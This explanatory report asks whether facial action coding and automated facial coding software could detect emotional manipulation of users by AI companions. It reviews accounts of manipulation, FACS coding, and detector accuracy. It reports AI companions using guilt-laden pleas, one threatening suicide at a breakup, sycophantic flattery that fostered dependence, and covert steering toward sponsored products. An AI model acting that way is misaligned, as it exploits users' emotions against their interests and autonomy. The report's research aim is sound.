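# Facial action coding as a test for emotional manipulation by AI companions

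## What would it mean to detect emotional manipulation from a face?

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for an ongoing personal relationship, such as a friendship or a romance. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples, though some people also have romances with general assistants such as ChatGPT. Companies make the widely used products and profit when users stay. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had dated a companion and collected chat excerpts from 13 of them. The companions asked for reassurance and ended nearly every turn with a question. One threatened suicide when its user tried to break up with it.

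One proposed way to detect emotional manipulation in such conversations is to film users while they talk to a companion, score their facial movements, and treat certain patterns as signs that the chatbot is steering them emotionally. The scoring would use the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a manual that describes any visible facial movement as a combination of numbered action units, such as AU4 (brow lowerer) or AU12 (lip corner puller). *MagicFace* (2025), a paper on editing faces in images, points out that action units describe what muscles do and carry no emotional interpretation. Trained people can score them from video, and so can software, which is called automated facial coding.

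A small study of websites came close to this design. Miletić, Kljun and Čopič Pucihar (2024), in *UX Design*, gave nine students tasks on five sites full of dark patterns, which are interface tricks that push people into choices they did not intend. Software scored the students' faces for positive and negative emotion, and the students rated their own frustration. The two measures did not match. A film-streaming site frustrated the students most, with an average rating of 81, and an app-download site frustrated them least, with 32, yet the negative-emotion scores for these sites were 28% and 27% respectively. Many students smiled while frustrated, perhaps because they felt self-conscious in a laboratory.

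The study also had no control condition, in which people would have done similar tasks on sites without the tricks. We therefore can't tell how much of any reaction came from the tricks rather than from slow pages or the camera.

### The chatbot's emotion, the user's emotion and the user's face

In this setting, "emotion" can refer to the chatbot's words, the user's feelings or the user's facial muscle movements, and it is easy to confuse them.

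Chatbots display emotion in text, and some have avatars with moving faces. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, use "emotional plausibility" for the illusion that a system understands how someone feels, and "emotional truth" for the user's recognition that it is not sentient. A person can have both at once. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study knew his companion was virtual but was still deeply moved by her wish that she could cook for him. We therefore can't infer what a user feels from the chatbot's display of emotion, or from the user's knowledge that the display is artificial.

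Affect is what the user feels. Researchers describe it by how pleasant (valence) and how intense (arousal) it is, or by a named emotion such as guilt. Bhat and Long use the word more narrowly, for bodily responses that come before a fully articulated emotion. The direct way to learn about affect is to ask people what they feel and have them answer in their own words or on a rating scale. This method, called self-report, can capture feelings that have no outward sign, but it depends on people noticing their feelings and describing them honestly.

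Here, an expression is a visible movement or configuration of the face, whatever caused it. Facial electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin to measure facial muscle activity, including contractions too small to see. Neither an expression nor an EMG reading is a measurement of feeling. Software can blur this distinction by returning several kinds of output together. *SeetaPsych v1.0* (2026), an open-source toolkit, takes one cropped picture of a face and returns probabilities for 16 action units, probabilities for seven expression categories including "happy" and "sad", and two numbers for valence and arousal. Someone who knows FACS can check the action units against the picture, but cannot tell from the picture alone whether the person was sad.

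### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) takes the prominent view that manipulation is intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The weakness may be a bias in reasoning, a desire, or an emotion such as guilt. People learn that someone has manipulated them only afterwards, if at all, and then they feel "played". A camera that records only the conversation would therefore miss the feeling most specific to manipulation. Unnoticed steering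 seems to be common with chatbots. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four participants noticed that the system was steering them toward sponsored products.

Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. If bypassing reason means what hypnosis or subliminal advertising supposedly does, almost no everyday tactic counts as manipulation, not even a guilt trip. If it means any non-rational influence, then graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview both count. Widening "reason" to include some emotional appeals would require saying which ones, which was the original question.

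On the trickery account Noggle proposed in 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. But nagging and emotional blackmail need not trick anyone. On pressure accounts, which cover those tactics, the manipulator makes refusing worse for the target, though not so bad that the target has no reasonable choice. In his newer "Mistake Account" (2025), Noggle tries to unite the two. On this account, trickery induces a faulty mental state, and pressure induces a choice that goes against the target's own better judgement.

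Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk argues that the trickery account fails. His later work treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer disregards whether the method reveals any reason to do what the influencer wants. Shlomo Cohen holds that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions, and that acts only resemble clear cases of it to a greater or lesser degree.

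Most of these accounts have a human manipulator in mind. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask what would carry over to software and settle on four dimensions:

- Incentive: influencing people in a certain way increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness.
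- Covertness: the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: on one version, the person would have been better off, on balance, without the system's action.

Carroll and colleagues do not combine incentive, intent, harm and covertness into a definition of manipulation, and they describe problems with each. A system can have an incentive and never act on it. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. Judging harm requires deciding which changes in a person are bad. They think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, but Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat it as a useful proxy that sometimes misleads.

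### Three messages

The differences matter when judging specific messages. The first two below come from Chen and Hiniker's participants, and the last is invented.

A student tells his AI companion that he is tired of studying and asks how it is doing. The companion responds by wondering whether he will stop talking to it once his life improves. This is similar to, but milder than, the guilt-laden pleas that De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025) catalogued in companions' replies to goodbyes in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*.

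A woman tells her AI companion that she gives up easily when things get hard. It replies that retreating "isn't weakness" but is smart, because she is protecting herself. She grows to trust it more and asks for its judgement more often.

A user is heartbroken when their AI companion truthfully tells them that the service will close next month and that their saved conversations will disappear unless they download them.

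| Account | Guilt-laden plea | Flattery the user enjoys | Sad but honest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Only if the user misses what the plea is for | Yes, if it exploits a weakness toward an aim the user cannot see | No |
| Bypassing reason | No if read strictly, yes if read loosely | No if read strictly, yes if read loosely | No, unless any emotional effect counts |
| Trickery | Yes, if the guilt does not fit the facts | Yes, if the praise is unwarranted | No |
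| Pressure | Yes | No | No |
| Carroll and colleagues' four dimensions | Depends on the training, the user's awareness and the outcome | Depends on the same facts | Little covertness and no evident harm from the telling |

The accounts disagree most about the plea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the target of a guilt trip often knows exactly what the other party wants, so the influence is hardly hidden. Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at covert guilt-tripping, and that strictly speaking it manipulates only a target who does not see through it. Some users see through it only in part. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform nudging her to chat, but she still thought he might need company more than she did. On the trickery account, whether the plea is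 manipulative depends on whether there is anyone to feel guilty about. If Bhat and Long are right that these systems feel nothing, the guilt is misplaced.

Flattery is especially hard to detect from a face because the user likes it, and a smile at flattery may look much like a smile at a good joke. Flattery can still do harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, even one conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Participants nevertheless trusted the flattering AI and preferred it, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same work. Training on human approval rewards whatever wins approval, which creates an incentive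 to flatter. But the pressure account does not class flattery as manipulation.

The honest message is not manipulative on any plausible account, yet it may well cause the most distress of the three. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar problem with an earlier definition of manipulation, which was broad enough to include a story that plays on the emotions.

The plea and the honest news both hurt the user, but most accounts that condemn anything here would group the plea with the flattery. A detector that looked for distress would flag the honest news that the service is closing and miss the flattery, while one that looked for pleasure would flag the flattery along with every enjoyable conversation.

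### From video to verdict

Suppose a camera had recorded the student's brow dropping as he read the plea. An observer would need to make four inferences to conclude from the recording that the companion manipulated him.

1. From video to action unit. The observer, human or software, decides that the change in the picture is AU4 and not a shadow or the rim of his glasses.
2. From action unit to affect. The lowered brow has to mean that he felt guilty or upset. People also lower their brows when they concentrate or when the screen is too bright.
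3. From affect to the message that caused it. He was already tired of studying, and that could be what upset him. A control condition helps here, for instance a reply of the same length and topic without the plea.
4. From cause to the verdict "manipulative". The message did upset him, and the observer must still decide whether it did so illegitimately.

Errors accumulate with each inference. As an illustration, if each of the first three inferences were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Better instruments can help with particular steps. Facial EMG picks up movements that a camera misses, and self-report gives a check on what the movement meant.

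The step from cause to verdict is a different sort of problem, which better measurement can't solve. Two chatbots might each tell their user that the user's sister is hurt because they haven't called. Both users feel the same guilt and make the same face, but the first chatbot is passing on what the sister said, while the second made it up to keep the conversation going. On the trickery account, only the second user is manipulated, and no one could tell from the recordings which user that is.

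The other accounts also depend on facts outside the face. To identify hidden influence, an observer must know what the user understood and could easily have found out. Whether reason was bypassed depends on how the user reached a decision, since a person can feel strongly while reasoning well. Judging harm requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Pressure comes closest to being something a person feels, but a patient can also feel it when a doctor truthfully describes the risks of refusing treatment. The pressure account therefore depends on whether someone imposed the consequences to get their way.

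For software, the facts about incentive and intent are even further removed from the user. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intention to an AI system based on the aims of its designers or of the product, or on effects that were foreseeable. Such evidence is found in training objectives and company documents.

Researchers can also examine the messages themselves. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. They built an interface that flags manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies and explains what hidden aim each might serve. In an experiment with 488 people, those who saw these disclosures moved 78% less toward the chatbot's position than those who did not. The interface did not need a camera, and there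 was little doubt that the chatbot was manipulative, because the researchers had set it up to pursue a harmful hidden objective.

A facial measure could still provide evidence of a message's effects. Klenk and Hancock (2019), replying to Susser and colleagues, argue that establishing that manipulative technology takes away people's autonomy requires empirical testing, not just a definition. Such tests need some record of how a message affected its reader. Action-unit scores might be part of that record if the inferences from video to feeling, and from feeling to message, are sound.

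## How does FACS turn a face into codes, and which movements are involuntary?

Around 1970, the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö worked out which movements the muscle groups of the face produce. He identified 23, according to iMotions, a company that sells software for analysing expressions. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen built on his work to create the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which they published in 1978 and revised with Joseph Hager in 2002. The Paul Ekman Group tells coders in *Facial Action Coding System* to use only the 2002 manual, which is 527 pages long.

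Units and muscles do not match one to one. The inner and outer parts of the forehead muscle can contract separately, producing two units, while three muscles together produce AU4. The twelve units below include every unit in the usual prototypes for happiness, sadness, anger and contempt.

| Unit | Name | Main muscle | What a coder sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU1 | Inner brow raiser | Frontalis, inner part | Inner ends of the brows rise |
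| AU2 | Outer brow raiser | Frontalis, outer part | Outer ends of the brows rise |
| AU4 | Brow lowerer | Corrugator and two neighbouring muscles | Brows drop and draw together |
| AU5 | Upper lid raiser | Levator palpebrae superioris | Eyes widen |
| AU6 | Cheek raiser | Orbicularis oculi, outer part | Cheeks lift, skin wrinkles beside the eyes |
| AU7 | Lid tightener | Orbicularis oculi, inner part | Eyelids tense and narrow the eye |
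| AU12 | Lip corner puller | Zygomaticus major | Lip corners rise diagonally |
| AU14 | Dimpler | Buccinator | Mouth corner tightens, often with a dimple |
| AU15 | Lip corner depressor | Depressor anguli oris | Lip corners turn down |
| AU17 | Chin raiser | Mentalis | Chin wrinkles and pushes the lower lip up |
| AU23 | Lip tightener | Orbicularis oris | Lips tighten and look thinner |
| AU24 | Lip pressor | Orbicularis oris | Lips press together |

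### Coding a reaction from start to finish

A coder starts from the person's neutral face, because some people have a permanent furrow between their brows or a mouth that turns up at rest. The coder then watches the video repeatedly, at normal speed and frame by frame, and decides which action units produced each change. The coder rates each unit's intensity as A (trace), B (slight), C (marked), D (severe) or E (the maximum for that person), and marks when the movement grows (onset), holds its peak (apex) and fades (offset). An L or R before the number means that only the left or right side moved. If a hand hides the mouth, the coder enters a code for "lower face not visible" instead of guessing.

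Suppose a companion writes, "I suppose you'll forget me once your exams are over," and a camera films the student reading it at 25 frames per second. For most of a second nothing moves. Then his brows draw together while their inner ends rise, his chin pushes up and his lips press shut. His face relaxes, and the left corner of his mouth lifts briefly. Timing from the moment the message appears, the coder might write:

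| Unit and intensity | Onset begins | Apex | Offset ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.80 s | 1.20–2.00 s | 2.60 s |
| 4C | 0.80 s | 1.20–2.00 s | 2.60 s |
| 17B | 1.40 s | 1.60–2.00 s | 2.40 s |
| 24B | 1.40 s | 1.60–2.00 s | 2.40 s |
| L12B | 3.00 s | 3.20–3.60 s | 4.20 s |

The first four units overlap, so the coder records them as one event, 1B+4C+17B+24B, followed by a second event, L12B. The brow is probably the hardest part to code, because AU1 pulls it up while AU4 pulls it down, and the coder has to infer both from the slant of the brows and the wrinkles above them.

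The coding is now complete, and it contains no emotion. Nothing in it would change if the student had been reading a bank statement.

### Training, agreement and time

The Paul Ekman Group estimates that learning FACS from the manual takes 50 to 100 hours. Certification requires passing a 34-question video exam, and the group warns that reliable coding of real recordings takes further practice.

Coders often measure their agreement by doubling the number of units they both scored and dividing by the sum of their two totals. If a second coder scored the student's half-smile as AU14 instead of AU12 and agreed on everything else, the result would be (2 × 4) ÷ 10, or 0.80. The coders would disagree about whether he smiled, but their agreement would still be above the 0.70 needed for certification.

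The confusion is realistic. In *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease*, AU14 was the only unit scored by both coders on which they did not reach acceptable agreement, and they had to settle it by discussion. The confusion could also matter a good deal, because *A Psychological Guide to Lower Face Botulinum Toxin Injections* (2026) links a one-sided AU14 to contempt.

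Coders usually agree fairly well. *A psychometric evaluation of the Facial Action Coding System* (Sayette et al., 2001) found good overall reliability for spontaneous reactions to smells, social stress and cues for nicotine craving. In *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*, two coders reached 0.83 on still pictures. For photographs of actors taken from varying angles, median agreement in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* was lower, at 0.71, and a quarter of the scores fell below about 0.54. For frame-by-frame coding of video, *Naturalistic Emotion Decoding From Facial Action Sets* gives an average kappa of 0.66. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so it runs lower than the simpler index, and the two aren't directly comparable. The average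 also hides weaker agreement on AU20 (lip stretcher), which was only fair.

Time is the bigger obstacle. In *FACS Background*, Erika Rosenberg, who teaches FACS, puts the average at 100 minutes of coding per minute of video. The coder for *Smiling doctor, satisfied patient* (2025) needed about 20 hours for a seven-minute consultation, or nearly three hours per minute. At those rates, an hour-long conversation with a companion would take about 100 to 170 hours to code. Human coders can score selected moments of an experiment, but monitoring ordinary users would require software.

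### Where the emotion names come from

Rosenberg thinks most facial behaviour probably expresses no internal state. Vendors can be less careful about linking movement to emotion; iMotions, for example, describes FACS as a set of movements that correspond to displayed emotions.

The emotion names come from separate tables that researchers apply after coding. A typical table lists 6+12 for happiness, 1+4+15 for sadness and 4+5+7+23 for anger. The student's brow fits the sadness entry, but AU15 is missing and the table has no rule for the pressed lips. Whether he "showed sadness" depends on how strictly the researcher reads the table.

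Coders can save time with EMFACS, or Emotion FACS, by scanning the video for combinations of action units that earlier work has associated with emotions and scoring only those events. The Paul Ekman Group concedes that agreement can be harder to reach, because coders must agree on which events to score as well as how to score them. The output is still a set of action units that someone has to interpret.

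Selective coding also risks circularity, because a coder who looks only for the predicted expressions will not record the others. There is good reason to code every movement, since nobody yet knows which ones, if any, occur when a person is being manipulated.

### Voluntary and involuntary pathways

People look to the face for evidence partly because they believe that some of its movements are involuntary, a belief that has a basis in anatomy. Facial muscles receive their signals from the facial nucleus, a cluster of nerve cells in the brainstem that has several sources of input. According to *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* (2026), signals for voluntary movement come from the primary motor and premotor cortex, while those for emotional expression come mostly from deeper structures such as the amygdala and hypothalamus. The main cortical source of emotional signals is the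 cingulate motor cortex, on the inner surface of the brain.

Brain injuries can impair voluntary smiles but not emotional ones, or the reverse. Miele, Lavorgna and colleagues (2022), in *Emotional facial palsy*, describe stroke patients who cannot smile symmetrically when asked but do so at a joke. Patients with emotional facial palsy, which is much rarer, can smile on request, but one side of the face is weak when something amuses them. Miele and colleagues advise doctors to test for it by telling funny stories. *Spontaneous Facial Expressions and Micro-expressions Coding* draws the strongest conclusion from such injuries, that the emotional and voluntary systems are entirely independent until they reach the facial nucleus.

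For *Facial gestures are enacted through a cortical hierarchy*, Ianni, Vázquez and colleagues (2026) recorded single cells in four cortical regions while macaques made threatening faces, smacked their lips at other macaques or chewed. Every region took part in all three movements, whereas the classic view assigns social gestures to the cingulate region and chewing to the outer regions. Activity in each region differed by gesture well before the face moved. It changed quickly in the primary motor cortex and stayed stable in the cingulate. Ianni and colleagues conclude that facial gestures are not merely reflexes, because the brain combines context and sensory information before producing them.

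The injury evidence and the recordings conflict less than they seem to, because an injury shows which regions a movement requires, while a recording shows which regions take part in it. A region can take part in every gesture but be necessary for only a few. Winrich Freiwald, who led the monkey work, points out in Rockefeller University's *How the brain creates facial expressions* that patients with such injuries can still move their muscles, but not in a particular context. The recordings were also limited to the cortex and to three macaque gestures.

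Both sides agree that spontaneous and deliberate signals reach the same muscles through the same nucleus, so a coder who sees AU12 cannot see where the signal came from. The coder could tell a spontaneous movement from a deliberate one only if the two looked different in some way.

### The Duchenne smile

The most famous candidate for an involuntary movement is AU6, which raises the cheeks. A smile that combines it with AU12 is called a Duchenne smile, after the nineteenth-century French neurologist Guillaume Duchenne. Ekman and his colleagues proposed that such smiles show real enjoyment, and they estimated that only 10–20% of people could raise their cheeks at will. In *The Duchenne smile* (1990), Ekman, Davidson and Friesen had people watch pleasant and unpleasant films individually. Duchenne smiles, unlike other smiles, were more frequent during the pleasant films and were associated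 with reports of positive emotion.

The estimate of 10–20% has not held up well. *Analysis of eye movements in the judgment of enjoyment and non-enjoyment smiles* (Perron and Roy-Charland, 2013) cites a later experiment in which 60% of adults raised their cheeks on purpose. Acting seems to be enough to produce a full Duchenne smile. The Psychologist reports that Gunnery and colleagues asked 96 students to role-play either real pleasure, at a good exam grade for example, or polite pleasure at an unwanted gift. Duchenne smiles made up 31% of the smiles in the first case and 24% in the second.

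AU6 may largely be a side effect of smiling hard. Girard, Shandar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile*, using 751 spontaneous smiles from 136 people. Participants heard a joke, sang an improvised song, had darts thrown near their heads and held a hand in ice water, rating their amusement after each task. With both units in the same model, an increase of one standard deviation in AU12 went with 0.25 standard deviations more amusement. For AU6 the figure was 0.08, too close to zero to be confident of any effect. The model explained only about 30% of the variation in amusement. AU12 was a far better predictor of AU6 than amusement was (0.63 against 0.05).

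AU6 is still of some use. Girard and colleagues found that, among intense smiles, stronger AU6 went with more amusement. Their ratings covered whole tasks rather than single smiles, which may have obscured the relationship. *Differences in Facial Expressions between Spontaneous and Posed Smiles* found stronger AU6 in spontaneous smiles even though AU12 was stronger in posed ones, which is hard to explain if AU6 only follows AU12.

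Other visible differences are no more dependable. *The Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Facial Movements Reveals the Left Side* (2023) found that the left corner of the mouth moves faster and further in posed smiles. But one study that Perron and Roy-Charland review found that 24% of deliberate smiles were lopsided, while another found 83%. A smile that includes AU6 is somewhat more likely to reflect enjoyment, but it may still be deliberate. Krumhuber and Kappas, in *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, found no article that fully supports treating AU6 purely as a sign of positive feeling.

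### Microexpressions

A microexpression is an emotional expression that lasts between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second. In theory, it appears involuntarily when someone tries to suppress a feeling. Researchers first noticed microexpressions in slowed-down recordings of psychotherapy, as Patterson and colleagues recount in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (2023). The link with lying came from an experiment in which nursing students hid their reactions to a film of amputations and burns. Patterson and colleagues object that microexpressions were proposed as an explanation after the results were known.

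In a more direct test for *Reading Between the Lies* (2008), Porter and ten Brinke showed people images ranging from puppies to a severed hand and told them to respond with a genuine, faked, neutral or masking expression. They then analyzed 697 expressions frame by frame. Dalhousie University's *Where the truth lies* (2008) reports that people who masked one emotion with another showed more inconsistent expressions, and that no participant faked emotions perfectly. Feelings do leak, but seldom as microexpressions, which made up only 2% of the total, as Burgoon notes in *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* (2018). When ten Brinke and Porter later studied real public pleas for missing relatives, they found six microexpressions among the liars and eight among the honest.

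Matsumoto and Hwang are more favourable, and argue in *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* (2018) that microexpressions can separate liars from truth-tellers. However, their results depend heavily on how long an expression can last and still count as a microexpression. Within the traditional limit of 0.2 seconds, truth-tellers showed none and liars showed almost none. Expressions became more frequent only when the limit rose to 0.4 seconds or more, which includes movements that an attentive person might simply notice.

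Zloteanu, Bull and colleagues found that skill at spotting microexpressions was unrelated to accuracy in judging lies. Burgoon cites the record of US airport officers trained to watch for such signs. Only 0.6% of the 61,000 passengers they referred to law enforcement in 2011 and 2012 were arrested, though arrest is a crude measure of whether someone was hiding something.

The theory also fits this setting poorly. It concerns feelings that a person wants to hide from someone, and a user alone in a bedroom usually has little reason to hide anything. If the companion's influence is covert, the companion's aim is hidden from the user, so the user's face cannot leak it.

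### What "involuntary" can mean for a user alone with a screen

A movement can be involuntary in a weak sense, meaning the person did not plan it, or in a strong sense, meaning the person could not have produced or prevented it at will. There is evidence that many everyday reactions are involuntary in the weak sense, but not that any unit in the table above is involuntary in the strong sense. For AU6, there is good evidence that it is not.

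People also have different degrees of control over their facial movements. *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous* (2024) scored participants on how well they could keep their faces still and how many action units they could produce in isolation. Researchers could give companion users the same two tasks before filming them.

People who are alone have fewer reasons, such as politeness, to put on an expression, but a camera can bring those reasons back. This may be why frustrated students smiled in Miletić and colleagues' study. A user who knows the companion can see their face might smile to please it, or keep a straight face to avoid setting off a detector.

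A movement that follows a message can fairly be called unplanned if the user has forgotten the camera and has no reason to perform. The student probably did not decide to lower his brow, though even an unplanned frown may have nothing to do with guilt. His half-smile came three seconds after the message, which gave him time to think, so it could have been spontaneous or a wry comment to himself.

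## How accurately does software find action units, in the laboratory and through a webcam?

Coding by hand takes 100 minutes or more for each minute of video. OpenFace 3.0, a free toolkit, does the same job in a little over a minute on a desktop computer without a graphics card. The software's usefulness depends on how often it agrees with a trained coder, which varies greatly from one action unit to another.

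### From picture to action unit

Hu, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *OpenFace 3.0*, describe how the toolkit processes each frame:

1. A small neural network finds the face, and the toolkit crops and straightens the picture around it.
2. Another network places landmarks, which are points that mark features such as the brows, eyes and lips. For each landmark, the network produces a map of likely positions and takes their weighted average.
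3. A network that originally learned to recognise people turns the picture into a list of numbers describing its appearance. The toolkit joins these numbers to the landmark positions.
4. From the combined numbers, the toolkit computes a separate list for each action unit. It links units whose lists are similar, forming a graph, and adjusts each list in light of the units linked to it.
5. The toolkit outputs a score for each unit. If the score passes a threshold, usually 0.5, the unit counts as present in that frame.

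The graph links movements that tend to occur together. A strong AU12 (lip corner puller) can raise the estimate for AU6 (cheek raiser) even if glasses hide the wrinkles beside the eyes. This helps on average, but the AU6 score then partly reflects AU12, which is a problem for anyone using AU6 to tell one kind of smile from another.

The toolkit learned to find action units from two collections of hand-coded laboratory video, BP4D and DISFA. Such collections are hard to enlarge because specialists have to label them frame by frame (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Bidirectional Learning of Facial Action Units and Expressions via Structured Semantic Mapping*).

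The released version of OpenFace 3.0 gives much less detail than a human coder. According to *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), it detects only the presence or absence of eight units, AU1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 25 and 26. In the earlier example, a coder recorded the student's reaction to his companion's message as 1B+4C+17B+24B, followed by L12B. At best, OpenFace 3.0 would return 1+4 and then 12, omitting the raised chin, the pressed lips, the intensities and the lopsidedness of the smile. By comparison, Py-Feat, which is also free, scores 20 units, and the commercial program FaceReader scores the left and right sides of the face separately.

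### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a user talks to a companion for five minutes in front of a camera that records 30 frames per second. That gives 9,000 frames, and a trained coder finds AU4 (brow lowerer) in 5% of them, or 450. The software has a recall of 0.6, so it finds 270 of those 450 frames and misses 180. It also has a false-positive rate of 5%, so it wrongly reports AU4 in about 428 of the other 8,550 frames.

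Precision is the share of the software's reports that are right:

precision = 270 ÷ (270 + 428) ≈ 0.39

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × (0.39 × 0.6) ÷ (0.39 + 0.6) ≈ 0.47

About three in five of the frames that the software marks as AU4 would be mistakes. This is hard to see from its overall accuracy, which would be about 93% of all frames. A program that never reported AU4 would be right about 95% of the time.

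F1 also depends on how common the unit is. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the software's precision would rise to 0.92 and its F1 to 0.73 if the person frowned half the time. An F1 score from one set of recordings therefore doesn't apply to another set in which people frown more or less often.

For this reason, researchers often report a second measure, AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen frame that contains the unit than to a randomly chosen frame that does not. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. AUC does not require a threshold, and it depends much less than F1 on how common the unit is.

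### Smiles are easy and frowns are hard

Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Fold*, tested ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, on BP4D+, a widely used collection of spontaneous expressions. They trained it on two-thirds of the people and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups until everyone had been in the test group. They then repeated this with new random groups. About 95% of F1 scores should fall within the margin below if only the grouping changes.

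| Unit | Share of frames | F1 | Margin | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU1 (inner brow raiser) | 10% | 0.45 | ±0.11 | 0.83 |
| AU2 (outer brow raiser) | 8% | 0.37 | ±0.09 | 0.79 |
| AU4 (brow lowerer) | 6% | 0.33 | ±0.12 | 0.81 |
| AU6 (cheek raiser) | 50% | 0.86 | ±0.02 | 0.94 |
| AU7 (lid tightener) | 66% | 0.89 | ±0.02 | 0.91 |
| AU12 (lip corner puller) | 58% | 0.89 | ±0.03 | 0.94 |
| AU14 (dimpler) | 60% | 0.82 | ±0.04 | 0.81 |
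| AU15 (lip corner depressor) | 11% | 0.44 | ±0.09 | 0.84 |
| AU17 (chin raiser) | 13% | 0.50 | ±0.06 | 0.85 |
| AU23 (lip tightener) | 17% | 0.56 | ±0.03 | 0.85 |
| AU24 (lip pressor) | 4% | 0.21 | ±0.16 | 0.87 |

The software did well on both units in the usual prototype for happiness, 6+12. For sadness, 1+4+15, it scored below 0.5 on every unit. For anger, AU7 was among the best-detected units, AU23 was in the middle, and AU4 was among the worst. The software was least accurate on AU24, the pressed lips that many people also associate with anger. The four units in the student's first reaction had an average F1 of only 0.37.

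The AUC figures are more favorable. AU24 has the lowest F1 in the table but a higher AUC than AU14, whose F1 is 0.82. The network usually gave frames with pressed lips (AU24) higher scores than frames without them, but pressed lips were so rare that false reports could easily outnumber true ones, as in the example above. An experimenter who compares average scores between two groups of messages needs good ranking, so AUC is the more relevant figure. An alarm that goes off whenever AU4 appears depends on precision and recall at a particular threshold, so the low F1 scores are a serious problem for that use.

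The margins also make it hard to say which detector is best. Regrouping the people could change the share of test frames with AU4 from 3% to 9%, and F1 changed with it. Averaged over all units, the margin was ±0.065. Hinduja and colleagues list 17 detectors published since 2021 whose average F1 on BP4D+ ranges from 0.627 to 0.668. That whole range is smaller than the margin, so a reported improvement of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due only to a lucky grouping.

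### Unfamiliar recordings

When a network is trained and tested on the same collection, the cameras, lighting and tasks are the same both times. To remove that advantage, Hinduja and colleagues trained a more elaborate network on four collections and tested it on a fifth, repeating this until each of the five had served as the test. Two of the collections are new here. GFT shows people in a group task, and UNBC shows patients with shoulder pain.

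| Test collection | Frames with AU4 | F1 for AU4 | Frames with AU12 | F1 for AU12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP4D | 20% | 0.55 | 56% | 0.86 |
| DISFA | 19% | 0.51 | 24% | 0.76 |
| BP4D+ | 6% | 0.34 | 58% | 0.88 |
| GFT | 4% | 0.11 | 26% | 0.77 |
| UNBC | 2% | 0.10 | 14% | 0.49 |

The rarer AU4 is, the lower the software's score for detecting it. This is a problem for filming people with a chatbot if they keep a fairly still face most of the time, as seems likely.

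Software can also do badly on a common action unit. AU14 was present in more than half of the GFT frames, yet its F1 was only 0.08, so the software must have missed it in nearly all of those frames. Human coders also find AU14 difficult, and different teams may have labelled it differently. Hinduja and colleagues suggest that the best threshold depends heavily on the recordings. Anyone who used such software on companion users would therefore need a hand-coded sample of those users to set the threshold and check how well the software worked.

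Wu and colleagues, who built a competing toolkit, tested the publicly available versions of five existing programs. On AFFW-AU, a large collection of videos filmed outside the laboratory, OpenFace 3.0 reached an average F1 of 0.40. OpenFace 2.0, Py-Feat and two versions of a toolkit called LibreFace scored between 0.32 and 0.34. Wu and colleagues' own toolkit scored 0.53, but they had trained it on other videos from the same collection.

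Hu and colleagues report F1 scores for OpenFace 3.0 of 0.60 on DISFA and 0.62 on BP4D, both of which were used to train it, while Wu and colleagues measured 0.73 and 0.28. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the released version reports the same eight units that Wu and colleagues test on DISFA, so it may suit DISFA better than BP4D. A published score may therefore not describe the program that a researcher installs.

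Some newer systems improve their action-unit scores by using emotion labels. Wu and colleagues' toolkit can adjust its action units according to the emotion category it has assigned to the face, which raised F1 by about 1.6%. Li and colleagues' system starts from the standard links between action units and emotions and revises them during training. Both methods may find more units, but if the software reports AU15 partly because it has classified the face as sad, a researcher can't cite AU15 as independent evidence of sadness.

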